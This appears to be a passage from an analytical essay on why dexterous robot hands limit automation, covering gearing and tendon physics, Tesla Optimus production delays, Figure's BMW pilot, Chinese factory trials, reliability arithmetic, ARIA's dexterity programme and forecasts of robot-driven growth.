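| Gear ratio | Force at the fingertip | Time for a quarter turn | Weight the motor seems to add to the fingertip | Lightest push that moves the joint |
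|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 N | 0.01 s | 4 g | 0.1 N |
| 100 | 20 N | 0.13 s | 400 g | 1 N |
| 300 | 60 N | 0.38 s | 3.6 kg | 3 N |

At a gear ratio of 10, the finger is quick and yields easily but can barely hold up half a glass of water. At 100, it has a useful amount of force. But if it bumps into an egg, it hits as though it weighed 400 g, although its moving part might weigh only 20 g, and the motor keeps pushing until the controller reacts. This is why engineers call highly geared joints stiff.

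High gearing also makes light touches hard to detect. A robot can estimate how hard it is pressing from the current in its motors, but at a gear ratio of 100, friction masks any touch of less than about 1 N, the weight of 100 g. Tactile fingertips avoid this problem by measuring the force before it reaches the gears. Software can make collisions gentler by slowing the finger down, but it can't remove the motor's inertia or recover a signal lost to friction.

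Heat limits how hard a motor can pull. A motor holding a jar still does no mechanical work, so all its electrical power turns into heat. Torque is proportional to current, but heat is proportional to the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times the heat. Inference Magazine notes that electric motors scale down very poorly for reasons like this. High gearing helps in one way, because gears that an outside force can't turn backwards can hold a grip with the power off.

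Moving the motors to the forearm makes room for bigger ones and keeps their weight out of the fingers. Human hands work similarly, with most of the muscle in the forearm and tendons running through the wrist. But a robot's tendons have to pull much harder than the fingertip pushes. If the tendon in the example runs 1 cm from the centre of the joint, producing 20 N at the fingertip takes a pull of 100 N.

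Some of that pull goes into friction. A cable that bends through an angle θ around a fixed guide keeps a fraction e^(−μθ) of its tension, where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is in radians. With μ at 0.1, each right-angle bend reduces the tension by about 15%, and three reduce it by 38%. The loss changes whenever the wrist bends, so the same pull from the motor can produce different forces at the fingertip. The rubbing also wears out the tendon.

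In Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* (2026), Jonathan Hurst expects the hands of future humanoids to still have tendons, forearm motors and high gearing, because fingers need so much force in so little space. He would put a spring between the motor and the finger. The spring gives way in a collision, and a sensor can measure the force from how far the spring stretches. He expects owners to replace tendons regularly, like the soles of their shoes. He also writes that no software will give today's precise industrial arms the soft touch that assembly work needs. Hurst works at Agility, which makes a humanoid called Digit.

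### Strength, speed and the number of joints

A human hand is still much stronger than the best-known robot hands. In the figures quoted earlier, NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and the Shadow hand each lift less than half of the 20 kg that an average man can lift with one hand. Those figures come from an article on robot dexterity by Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*. Inference Magazine also quotes his estimate that a strong man can lift more than 100 kg with both hands. The robot hands are old designs (NASA sent Robonaut 2 to the International Space Station in 2011), so these figures probably understate what a hand designed in 2026 could lift. A maker's payload figure is also usually a safe working load, while Potter's figures for people are closer to a maximum.

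The gearing example suggests why strength is hard to add. If four of those fingers each press an object against the palm with 20 N, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, friction can hold about 8 kg. Holding 20 kg the same way would take 49 N from each finger. With the same motors, the gear ratio would have to rise from 100 to 245, and each fingertip would then hit things as though it weighed 2.4 kg. Bigger motors would avoid that but would make the forearm heavier. The Shadow hand already weighs a little over 4 kg with its forearm, while an 80 kg man's hand and forearm weigh about 1.8 kg.

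Speed seems to be less of a problem, at least without a load. People can tap a finger about six times a second. If each tap moves the finger down and back through 30 degrees, the joint turns at an average of 360 degrees a second, half the top speed of the example motor at a ratio of 100.

The Optimus hand has 25 degrees of freedom, counting the forearm, which matches NEO's hand and is close to the human hand's 27. More joints let a hand make more shapes, but each one adds a motor, a set of gears and a tendon that can fail.

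### The production stoppage in 2025

In January 2025, Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, according to International Business Times. The goal soon fell to about 5,000, and TeslaMagz reports a further cut to roughly 2,000.

Particle.news' *Tesla's Optimus Robot Output Hits Only Hundreds, Missing 5,000-Unit Target* says Tesla stopped buying parts in June to overhaul the design, and that most of its unfinished robots still needed hands and lower forearms. Drew's *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots*, published in The Information, names the hands among the main causes of the delay. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) reports that assembly stopped temporarily because dexterous hands were difficult to make.

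Much of this coverage repeats what insiders told The Information, so the number of outlets carrying the story adds little support. But the story fits Musk's remarks to investors in October 2025, when he said that Optimus 2 was "almost impossible to manufacture" and that Tesla had since made radical improvements.

It is unclear how many robots Tesla built that year. Particle.news says a few hundred, but Electrek found no evidence of even hundreds. Electrek also reports that Musk didn't answer when asked about the number on the January 2026 earnings call, though International Business Times quotes him mentioning "several hundred units" on the same call.

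### Optimus in late 2026

Tesla closed its Model S and Model X production lines in Fremont, California, in May 2026 to make room for Optimus. By July, Musk was calling the robot the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up, because every part was new and no supply chain existed. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reported that Tesla had dropped references to mass production from its investor presentation.

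The Information reported in September that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, up from several dozen in the second quarter. According to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026), the hands were a central bottleneck, along with supply shortages and faulty production machinery. Tesla wanted to reach 1,000 robots a week by the end of the year and eventually 20,000.

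Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată* gives more detail from the same report. V3's hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts. Workers assemble much of this by hand because automatic equipment sometimes misaligns the parts. Some of the touch sensors have also failed. For the next version, Tesla is developing a "sensing glove", a covering that would hold the touch sensors and let Tesla replace them without replacing the whole hand.

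On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun producing Optimus on its high-volume line in Fremont. In its letter to shareholders, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, the company called these robots "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured". But it didn't disclose how many it had built or sold (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

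Musk now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that Musk first wants to solve problems with the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. When an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing, an Optimus engineer named the hand and some custom gears that might not be reliable enough. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they can't heal. According to 易, Tesla executives said most of the rest of the electromechanical design was stabilizing.

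Tesla's AI isn't ready either. TradingPedia says Optimus does only precisely defined tasks in controlled settings, despite training on more than 500,000 hours of real-world data. Playtech says the robot can take days to learn even a basic task and behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Musk has promised that a video by the end of the year will show Optimus doing tasks nobody programmed in advance. In July he had dismissed other companies' impressive demonstrations as "pre-programmed or remote controlled".

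Human-level AI would therefore solve only part of Tesla's problem. It might learn a new task in minutes and cope with surprises, but it would still have to work with whatever touch sensors were left and avoid wearing out the fingers. Tesla seems to expect the robots to keep needing repairs. TradingPedia reports that the company will lease them to its first customers, partly so that it can take them back for mechanical improvements.

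Slow assembly limits how many robots an AI could control, but a hand that takes a worker hours to put together may still work well once it is finished. If Tesla had skilled operators use V3 for a month of ordinary factory work, it would learn which jobs the hand can do and which parts break first, though failure rates in service also depend on how carefully the controller moves.

### Using grippers instead

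Most robots in factories and warehouses avoid these problems because they don't have human-like hands. Brooks writes that the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s, is still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. The other common type uses suction cups. Brooks thinks nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

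A gripper is easier to build because it may need only one motor, which can sit behind the jaws. It has no tendons to route through a wrist, so engineers can make it sturdy. Some grippers need no motor, because compressed air can close the jaws or create the suction.

An arm can also swap tools using a tool changer, a coupling at the wrist that lets it put down a gripper and pick up a suction cup or a screwdriver. If a change takes 10 seconds, it adds only 0.02 seconds per part when the robot then packs 500 identical parts, but repairing one bicycle with 20 tool changes takes more than three extra minutes.

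Grippers and tools therefore suit work that repeats the same few grasps, such as loading machines, stacking boxes, sorting parcels and screwing down lids of a standard size. Businesses can also change the objects to make them easier to grip. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction cups developed together, because a suction cup picks up a soft package faster than anything else. A company that wants a factory without people could similarly redesign its products to suit its robots.

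ALOHA's operators and Physical Intelligence's robots showed that a pair of grippers can also do many household jobs. Grippers do worst when a robot has to move an object within one hand, or hold one thing while the same hand does something else. A second arm or a clamp can often take the place of the missing fingers. The robot can also put a key down and pick it up at a better angle, if it has somewhere to put the key.

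Agility Robotics says robots that work among people don't need to look just like them. On this view, today's five-fingered robots are like early aircraft with flapping wings, which inventors copied from birds because they didn't yet understand flight. Musk evidently disagrees. On the July call, according to AllMind's transcript, his head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave another reason for copying the hand. He said that if Optimus has a human shape, it can learn by watching Tesla's factory workers and videos of people doing other jobs.

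Tesla is therefore building a difficult hand partly because of how it wants to train its AI. A more capable AI could watch a mechanic use ten fingers and work out how to do the same job with two grippers and a clamp, so it could often do without a human-like hand. It would have more trouble starting a nut on a bolt behind a dashboard, where there is room for only one hand and nowhere to attach the clamp.

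## Figure's humanoid robots in a BMW factory

Musk wants to be sure that an Optimus won't wear out after a month. The surest way to check is to put robots to work for much longer. Figure, whose Helix controller runs its humanoids, did this in 2025 at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina.

The robot, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put three of them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial arms welded them together. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot had about 2 seconds to place a part within 5 mm of its target position. The whole cycle could take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 for loading.

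Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, while BMW Group says ten. Both say the robots ran for about 1,250 hours, handled more than 90,000 parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars. They say the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, or 25 weeks. Figure mentions six months of daily running, so the robots presumably spent the other months on testing and practice.

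The press had already questioned the scale of the work. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI exaggerating…?* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that, according to a BMW spokesman, only one robot worked at a time. The spokesman said it practised outside production hours until some time in March, when it began doing the same job on the live line.

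Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the whole pilot used two robots. If they shared the work equally, each ran for about 625 hours, which a person working 40 hours a week would reach in less than four months.

The totals also imply a rough average pace for the whole pilot. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or one per car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, slower than the one every 84 seconds that the line required. This doesn't show that the robots were too slow, because they may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, or the hours may include tests.

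### Accuracy and breakdowns

Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift. It also wanted no interventions, which it defined as a person having to pause or reset the robot. It published these targets but not the results. BMW says the pilot succeeded and that the move from the laboratory to the factory went faster than expected, but it doesn't give an error rate either.

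Meeting both targets together is harder than it looks. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that got 99% of cycles right would get about four wrong. To finish the shift without help, it would have to detect and correct those mistakes itself.

Figure AI calls the hardware failures "minimal", without giving a count, and says the forearm failed most often. Engineers had packed three joints into a small space that was hard to cool. The forearm also held cables that moved with the wrist and a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the next model, Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

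A better AI could not have made that change by controlling Figure 02 differently, though it could have helped design the new wrist. The failures also occurred during a job that was fairly easy for a hand, because the parts were rigid and the robot did the same few movements all day.

### From success rates to stoppages

How much reliability a factory needs depends on how often a failure stops the work and how long it takes to start again. For one robot, the expected number of stoppages in a shift is roughly

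S = n(1 − p)(1 − r) + H/M

where n is the number of cycles in the shift, p is the chance that a cycle succeeds, and r is the share of failures that the robot fixes by itself. H is the length of the shift in hours and M is the average number of working hours between breakdowns.

The table assumes a line with a one-minute cycle and a ten-hour shift, so n is 600. It also assumes that the robot can't fix any of its mistakes, that it breaks down once every 100 hours on average, and that each repair takes four hours. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that people took about six minutes to restart a warehouse line after an early picking robot failed, and the table uses that figure for each failed cycle.

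| Cycles that succeed | Failed cycles per shift | Breakdowns per shift | Average time lost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.1 | 60 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 28 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 0.1 | 24 minutes |

At a 99% success rate, the robot needs someone's help six times a shift. At 99.99%, it fails about once in 17 shifts, but the factory still loses an average of 24 minutes a shift to breakdowns. Improving control further would save little more time unless it also made breakdowns rarer. If workers could swap in a spare robot within ten minutes and repair the broken one later, the average loss from breakdowns would fall to one minute a shift. In one of Figure's videos from BMW, Del Rey noticed a second robot standing idle beside the one at work, but BMW wouldn't say whether it was a spare.

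Failures add up when a job has several steps. If the robot places each part correctly 99% of the time and has to place three per cycle, only 97% of cycles succeed. That means about 18 failures a shift, compared with six if 99% of cycles succeeded. To get 99% of cycles right, the robot needs to place each part correctly about 99.7% of the time.

Failures also add up across a factory. Suppose 20 robots work in a row with no stock of parts between them, so that a failure at one station stops them all. If each robot succeeded in 99% of its cycles, the line would spend more time stopped than running. At 99.99%, it would lose about seven minutes a shift to failed cycles. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a stoppage can cost a car maker $2 million an hour, or $200,000 for six minutes. Factories can keep small stocks between stations to absorb short stoppages, but the stocks take up space and don't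 help for long when a robot needs repairs.

The companies that developed those early picking robots found the step from 99% to 99.99% almost as difficult as reaching 99%, and unfamiliar items kept lowering the success rate. Having the robot retry is often easier than making it fail less. If the robot at 99% fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, r is 0.9 and it needs rescuing only 0.6 times a shift, the same as a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time and never recovers. Parcel sorting suits this approach because a robot can usually pick up a parcel it has missed. At 550 attempts an hour, each retry takes less than seven seconds.

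A human-level AI should be good at retrying, since it could see what went wrong and choose another method. That would matter most in unfamiliar situations. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that today's humanoids fail rapidly when they face a task they haven't been trained well for.

### Results from Chinese factories

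Chinese companies have published more about success rates than Figure has. In March 2026, a humanoid made by Xiaomi spent three hours supplying special nuts at a station in the company's electric-car factory. It kept up with the line's fastest cycle, 76 seconds, and succeeded 90.2% of the time. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that the robot had reached 98% by July, compared with about 99% for people. With a 76-second cycle, those rates would mean about eight failures per eight-hour shift for the robot and about four for a person.

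The robot's error rate therefore fell almost fivefold in four months. That is quick for a redesign of the hand, so software and training probably account for much of the improvement, though Xiaomi may also have changed some of the hardware. Chip.pl notes that Xiaomi hadn't disclosed how often people had to step in, how long it took to correct a mistake or how often the robot needed servicing. The comparison with people is incomplete without those figures, because a robot that drops a nut might need a technician, while a worker will normally just pick up another.

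Leju, another Chinese robot maker, has installed 15 of its Kuavo humanoids at a company that makes wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that after a year they had run for about 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

The 1,000 hours is almost certainly the total for all the robots. If each had run that long, it would have handled only about four parts an hour. Divided among 15 robots, 1,000 hours is about 67 hours each, less than two working weeks. City News Service says the average time between breakdowns has "met required standards", but gives neither the time nor the standard. Even if no robot broke down in its 67 hours, that would be little evidence of whether a hand lasts a year.

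UBTech, based in Shenzhen, told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 manages 30% to 50% of a worker's output on jobs such as stacking boxes and moving parts. Jacobs adds in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person has to change the robot's hands for different tasks, and that continuous factory work will need more durable joints. UBTech is developing a hand that can do several jobs without being changed.

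In the United States, Agility's Digit robot moves containers commercially in a warehouse for the clothing company Spanx. Hurst writes for Agility Robotics that the first humanoids mostly do this kind of work, along with sorting packages and assembling simple kits of parts. These jobs are useful tests of legs, arms and batteries, but they require little finger dexterity.

### Wear that software can reduce

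Some failures that look like hardware problems are control problems. When the Kuavo robots arrived at the bearing factory, their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily. Engineers solved this with about 15,000 practice grasps, adjusting the grip force and the software as they went. Changes in lighting, oil on the floor and people walking past also disrupted the robots until the engineers had collected more data in the factory.

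Better control can make the hardware last longer too. Xiaomi's robot has force sensors and can give way when a flexible panel catches on something, instead of pushing harder. This protects the gears as well as the panel. A ball bearing's expected life is roughly proportional to 1/P³, where P is the load, so reducing the load by 20% nearly doubles its life. Reducing a motor's current by 20% cuts the heat generated in its windings by 36%, which would help in a forearm that is hard to cool.

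A robot can only be so gentle, because it has to lift the part and hold it firmly enough not to drop it. Each repetition also bends the same cables. Suppose a cable can survive 20 million bends. If it bends ten times in a one-minute cycle, it would last nearly 13 years of ten-hour weekday shifts, but less than four years if the robot worked around the clock. A cable that survives only a million bends would last about ten weeks of continuous work. An AI that found a way to do the job with half as many bends would double these times, but the cable would still break eventually.

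An AI could also prevent many breakdowns from interrupting work. Some industrial arms already have monitoring systems that predict failures, so technicians can replace a part during a planned break. Human-level AI might do this better, for example by noticing that a finger needs slightly more current than it did last week. Technicians could then replace a worn tendon before it interrupted work, though the replacement would still cost money.

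A person still has to fit the new tendon. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe even robots in "dark factories", which run without workers or lights, scheduling a break so that a person can come in and make repairs. Full automation would require robots to make those repairs too. A robot should be able to swap a whole hand fairly easily if engineers design the hand for it. Threading a tendon through a finger would be much harder, so a factory without people might have to throw away hands that a technician could have fixed.

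### Hands with jointed fingers in service

Figure's robots were already using jointed fingers at BMW when Brooks wrote in September 2025 that such fingers weren't yet strong or durable enough for industrial work. Brooks knows the market well. Rethink Robotics, which he founded in 2008, sold thousands of robots to factories around the world, along with parallel-jaw grippers and suction cups for them.

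Figure 02 has jointed fingers and did a real industrial job. Its fingers evidently had enough force to handle sheet metal, and they weren't the part that failed most often. If loading parts for cars that customers will buy counts as an industrial application, Brooks's claim was already too strong when he published it.

He may still be right about the hands' lifetime. A robot that loaded three parts every 84 seconds for 20 hours a day would handle the pilot's 90,000 parts in 35 days, so the whole pilot involved only about as many grasps as a little over a month of heavy use. Figure also hasn't said how many fingers or hands it replaced during the pilot. Leju's 67 hours per robot and Xiaomi's success rates don't show that a hand can last for years either. Tesla has postponed deliveries of Optimus partly because it isn't satisfied with the fingers' durability.

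Other buyers are avoiding the question by using interchangeable tools. BMW Group planned to start a pilot at its Leipzig plant in summer 2026 with AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the company Hexagon. Workers can fit it with different hands, grippers or scanners for different jobs, including assembling high-voltage batteries. If a gripper can do the job, a buyer has little reason to wait for a more durable hand.

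Figure continues to build robots with hands. In June 2026 BMW announced a second job at Spartanburg for Figure 03, whose hands have tactile sensors and cameras in the palms. The robot also charges wirelessly, which should let it spend more time working. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot has to take loose parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the robot's first demonstration of this work. Because the parts arrive unsorted, the fingers will have to grasp them from many angles and will probably bump into neighbouring parts more often than at the welding fixture.

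## How much hardware development would delay full automation

If jointed hands still wear out too soon when human-level AI arrives, full automation will have to wait for better ones. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how fast robots could multiply once such hardware problems no longer hold them back. In its scenario, robots build factories that make more robots. It tentatively estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, though it later says a few years. The most recent doubling took six years.

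### What the one-year estimate assumes

One of Forethought's two methods starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. (The note prints both figures as billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, the sector could reproduce its own capital in about two years. Forethought thinks control by very capable AI could make the sector two to four times as productive, which cuts the estimate to a year or less. But people did much of the work that produced the $2.6 trillion, so the estimate holds only if robots can do everything those people did.

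The other method starts from hypothetical humanoid robots that cost $100,000 each and can do every physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might produce six times as much, because it works day and night (a factor of three) and matches the most productive workers (a factor of two). It would earn $240,000 a year and pay for a copy of itself in five months. Forethought raises this to one to two years, because building factories that quickly would be expensive. It then lowers the figure to about a year or less, because AI could do the desk work that people now do to make a robot.

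The five-month result assumes that a robot working day and night produces 200% of a worker's output per hour. At 40%, about what UBTech reports for its Walker S2, the result would be 25 months. Durability also matters, because if a robot took a year to pay for its replacement and wore out after a year, the number of robots would never grow.

Forethought's estimate applies once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. That requires motor skill, which human-level AI may lack at first, and a robot body that lets a skilled controller do what a person can. Any years spent developing that body come before the one-year doublings.

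Forethought predicts that AI will direct human workers before robots replace them, because directing workers requires only cognitive advances. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow what they are doing and advise them. Forethought estimates a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and another twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, and rounds the combined gain to about tenfold. The threefold figure is probably optimistic, because it comes from comparing the top firms with the average, and some of that gap must reflect better products and machines. Forethought expects demand for labour to drive the development of robots that replace workers completely, but only once people can't work any more efficiently.

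### How far existing bodies could go

Inference Magazine doubts that existing robots could do "100% of human tasks", even if a superintelligent AI trained them in perfectly realistic simulations. The Financial Times opinion column *AI does not mean the robots are coming* adds that power is a problem. A factory arm can draw electricity from the mains, but a humanoid will probably need a battery, and a bigger battery adds weight and cost.

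Levine thinks smarter AI reduces what the hardware has to do. He told Patel that traditional factory robots must repeat a movement very precisely, while a robot that sees and corrects its own errors can use a cheaper, less precise arm. ALOHA's operators threaded cable ties with such arms by correcting errors by eye. But visual correction can't make up for an arm that is too weak. Much of the time Levine spends on hardware goes to thinking about reliability and cost, and he regards the number of fingers a robot needs as an open question.

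A reader of Inference Magazine suggested that there would at first be too few robots, and that they wouldn't be good enough to replace people at most tasks. People would do the physical work of research and build better robots, which would speed up further research, until research and robot building could continue without people. The reader expected a substantial delay before then, since factories and power plants take years to build.

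### A British programme to build better hands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, started a programme for dexterous robot hardware in 2024. Its progress gives some idea of how long such work takes at today's pace. Jenny Read, the programme's director, set out the plan in *Robot Dexterity* (2024). She wanted to transform robot manipulation within five years, by about 2029. Teams would begin with components such as sensors and actuators, then combine the best ones into complete hands.

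Read disputes the usual conclusion that a robot's hardware suits a task if a human can do the task by teleoperation. She argues that the human brain is adaptable enough to work around the robot's defects. She would rather design the body and the controller together, so that the shape and softness of a hand do part of the controller's job. Her argument is a good objection to building robots that need huge amounts of computing to do something simple. It is a weaker objection to the claim that better software could control existing hardware, because a human-level AI might be as adaptable as the operator.

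The programme began with £57 million for 25 teams working on 26 projects, according to the University of Cambridge's *Three Cambridge robotics projects part of £57m ARIA programme*. The Next Web's *UK’s answer to DARPA backs synthetic muscles and e-skin* named the first ten teams in February 2025. The budget had grown to £94 million by December 2026, according to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*.

Several teams are working on electronic skin. Inference Magazine describes several designs, including resistive skins, magnetic skins, and a continuous conducting sheet. Software locates pressure on the sheet from changes in voltage, which should reduce the need for separate wiring at every point.

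Other teams want to replace electric motors with artificial muscles. One muscle for finger joints has liquid droplets and electrodes between thin layers, and contracts when current reaches the electrodes. Another is a rubbery material that contracts but needs a very high voltage, which the team is trying to reduce. Some teams are also trying to use fewer gears. In one project, clutches would send power from a single gearbox to several joints. Shadow Robot (2025), which makes the hand that OpenAI used, announced £11 million for two projects on hand design and power distribution that it leads with partners.

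### Results by late 2026

Artimus Robotics makes soft muscles that use electric forces to move liquid. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, the company reports the most striking early result, a tenfold increase in the muscles' force for a given weight since its project began. It doesn't compare the muscles with an electric motor. The company has also used them in a first dexterous manipulator, but some steps in making the muscles are still slow. Vsim, a software company, says its simulator has cut the time needed to train a robot for a task from hours to minutes.

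Touch sensors are closer to use. A University of Cambridge team has built a miniature fingertip sensor that measures forces in three dimensions and detects slipping. Touchlab, another company in the programme, put its TACTO skin on the fingertips of a Shadow hand and showed it at a robotics conference in June 2026. In one experiment the skin helped a robot keep hold of melting ice.

In ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, says the skin kept working while different people demonstrated it repeatedly at a conference. That is encouraging, but conferences last only a few days, and Hussein adds that sensors that perform well in a laboratory can still wear out or give inconsistent readings. Rich Walker of Shadow Robot says real progress would be a hand that could reliably unscrew lids from bottles of different sizes and materials. GPT-6 Astra failed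 to unscrew a bottle cap with a two-jaw gripper, so unscrewing lids would be a useful test of both the hand and the AI.

None of these results is the cheap, capable hand that Read set out to create. In December 2026, ARIA listed 25 of the 26 projects as active and one, on braided air-powered muscles, as closed. It is now spending more on combining components into complete systems. In February 2027, ARIA plans to choose a partner to run a workshop and business hub for robotics teams, with up to £10 million for two years and a possible two-year extension. It will spend up to £20 million more on turning the programme's research into products. If extended, the hub could still be helping teams with their first products in 2031.

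### Which steps AI could speed up

According to Inference Magazine, AI would greatly help with this kind of research but wouldn't remove the need to build and test things. The table separates the work AI could help with from the building and testing that would still be needed.

| Step | What human-level AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a material | Search past results and predict how candidates will behave | Measuring samples, partly to correct the predictions |
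| Designing a sensor or joint | Compare layouts, weights and costs in simulation | Checking what the simulation gets wrong |
| Making a prototype | Design the parts and direct technicians | Machining, moulding, delivery and assembly |
| Testing for wear | Plan the tests and spot early signs of failure | Running parts until they fail |
| Starting manufacture | Design the production line | Building the machines and finding suppliers |

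Suppose a five-year project consists of three years of thinking and two years of building and testing. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to two years. If its designs were also good enough to halve the number of prototypes, the project might take one year.

Wear tests are hard to speed up. A cable that has to survive 20 million bends takes 116 days to test at two bends a second. Testing a hundred cables at once shows how much they vary but takes just as long. At ten bends a second the test would take 23 days, but the cable might heat up and fail in a way it wouldn't in normal use. An AI could save more time by choosing a design it already had good reason to trust.

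Hardware projects seem to spend much of their time waiting for money and skilled engineers. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes Amodo Design, an engineering firm that supports more than 55 of the agency's teams and has saved some of them up to 12 months. One team, developing equipment for observing the Arctic, went from an idea to a field-ready battery prototype in three months. ARIA says this could have taken up to four years with traditional funding. This is presumably one of the agency's best examples, and development of a robot hand might not speed up as much as development of a battery. Human-level AI would make engineering advice plentiful. It could also direct people to machine and assemble the parts, so it wouldn't need dexterous robots to develop better robots.

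ARIA's pace also reflects its budget of £94 million, which is less than 1% of the $20 billion at which investors may value Physical Intelligence. If human-level AI were already available and robot hands were the main thing holding it back, companies would probably spend far more on hands and could try many designs at once.

The length of the delay also depends on when human-level AI arrives, because engineers are improving robot hands in the meantime. For example, suppose that good enough hands would be ready in 2040 at today's pace. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 and tripled the pace, the remaining ten years of work would take three years and four months. If it arrived in 2038, the remaining two years of work would take eight months.

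Companies would then have to make the hands in large numbers. Tesla aims to reach a rate of only about 52,000 robots a year by the end of 2026, and eventually about a million a year. Forethought expects that producing millions of humanoids will take years, even after someone has developed a perfect one.

### Why partial automation comes sooner

Robots can be very useful without doing everything. Suppose they can do a share *f* of the hours of manual work that go into a product, and people must do the rest. Each product then takes 1 − *f* times as much human time as before, so output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − *f*) times its previous level. That limit is five times if robots do 80% of the work and 20 times if they do 95%.

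This assumes that robots are plentiful and need no human help. The last column of the table assumes that every hour of robot work requires three minutes (5% of an hour) of human supervision or repair. All the figures are illustrative.

| Share of work robots do | Most that output per worker can rise | The same, with 5% supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 4.2 times |
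| 95% | 20 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 17 times |
| 100% | No limit | 20 times |

Supervision matters more as robots take over more of the work. One Amazon worker feeds three Vulcan robots, which together stow about 2.8 times as many items an hour as a person does, so output per worker would be at most 2.8 times as high even if the robots could handle every item.

Partial automation could therefore make a country much richer, but it wouldn't produce the repeated doublings that Forethought describes. Suppose that making a robot and all its parts takes 1,000 hours of manual work, and that a million people each do 2,000 hours of this work a year. Without robots, they could make 2 million robots a year. If robots did 95% of the work, the same people could make 40 million a year, but adding more robots wouldn't raise that number. Starting from none, there would be 40 million robots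 after one year, 80 million after two, 160 million after four and 320 million after eight. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last, unless more people joined in or robots took over more of the remaining 5%.

Partial automation will therefore come before full automation, because it spreads each time robots become good enough at another common task, while full automation requires robots that can do the hardest one. Read sees a lot of scope for more robots in warehouses and recycling plants, but little in homes or personal care. Adoption of simpler robots is going ahead anyway. UKRI's *Robotics adoption programme*, a separate British scheme, is spending £52 million between April 2026 and March 2030 to help organisations try out and adopt robots.

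### Changing the work to suit the robot

The robots' share of the work can also rise without better hands. Brooks writes that humanoid builders are promising customers a robot that can take over existing jobs without changing how the work is done. A company willing to change its process can often use a simpler robot, as shippers do when they choose soft packages that suit suction cups.

A factory could make similar changes to its products. If a hole has a sloping rim 3 mm wide, a peg that misses by up to 3 mm can slide into place. A clip that snaps shut can replace a screw that someone has to start by hand. Designers can also leave out a fiddly part. If a product takes 100 hours of manual work and people do 20 of them, a redesign that eliminates ten of those 20 hours doubles output per worker, as would a robot hand that could do that work.

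Human-level AI should be good at redesigning products to suit robots because most of that is desk work. It could look through every product a company makes for steps a gripper can't do, then test alternatives in simulation. The company would still have to pay for new moulds and machinery, and customers might not like the redesigned products.

Robots can also take whatever shape suits the new process. Levine told Patel that a robot is more like a car or a bulldozer than a mechanical person, and could be tiny or 100 feet tall. Brooks expects plenty of robots in 15 years, many with wheels and two-jaw grippers, though he thinks people will still call them humanoids.

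Redesign helps least with things that already exist. Plumbers have to repair the pipes in old houses, and mechanics will work on today's cars for many years. Robot nurses would have to handle patients as they are. Some of these jobs might shrink as owners replace old equipment with versions that robots can repair, but that could take longer than developing a better robot hand.

### Forecasts and their assumptions

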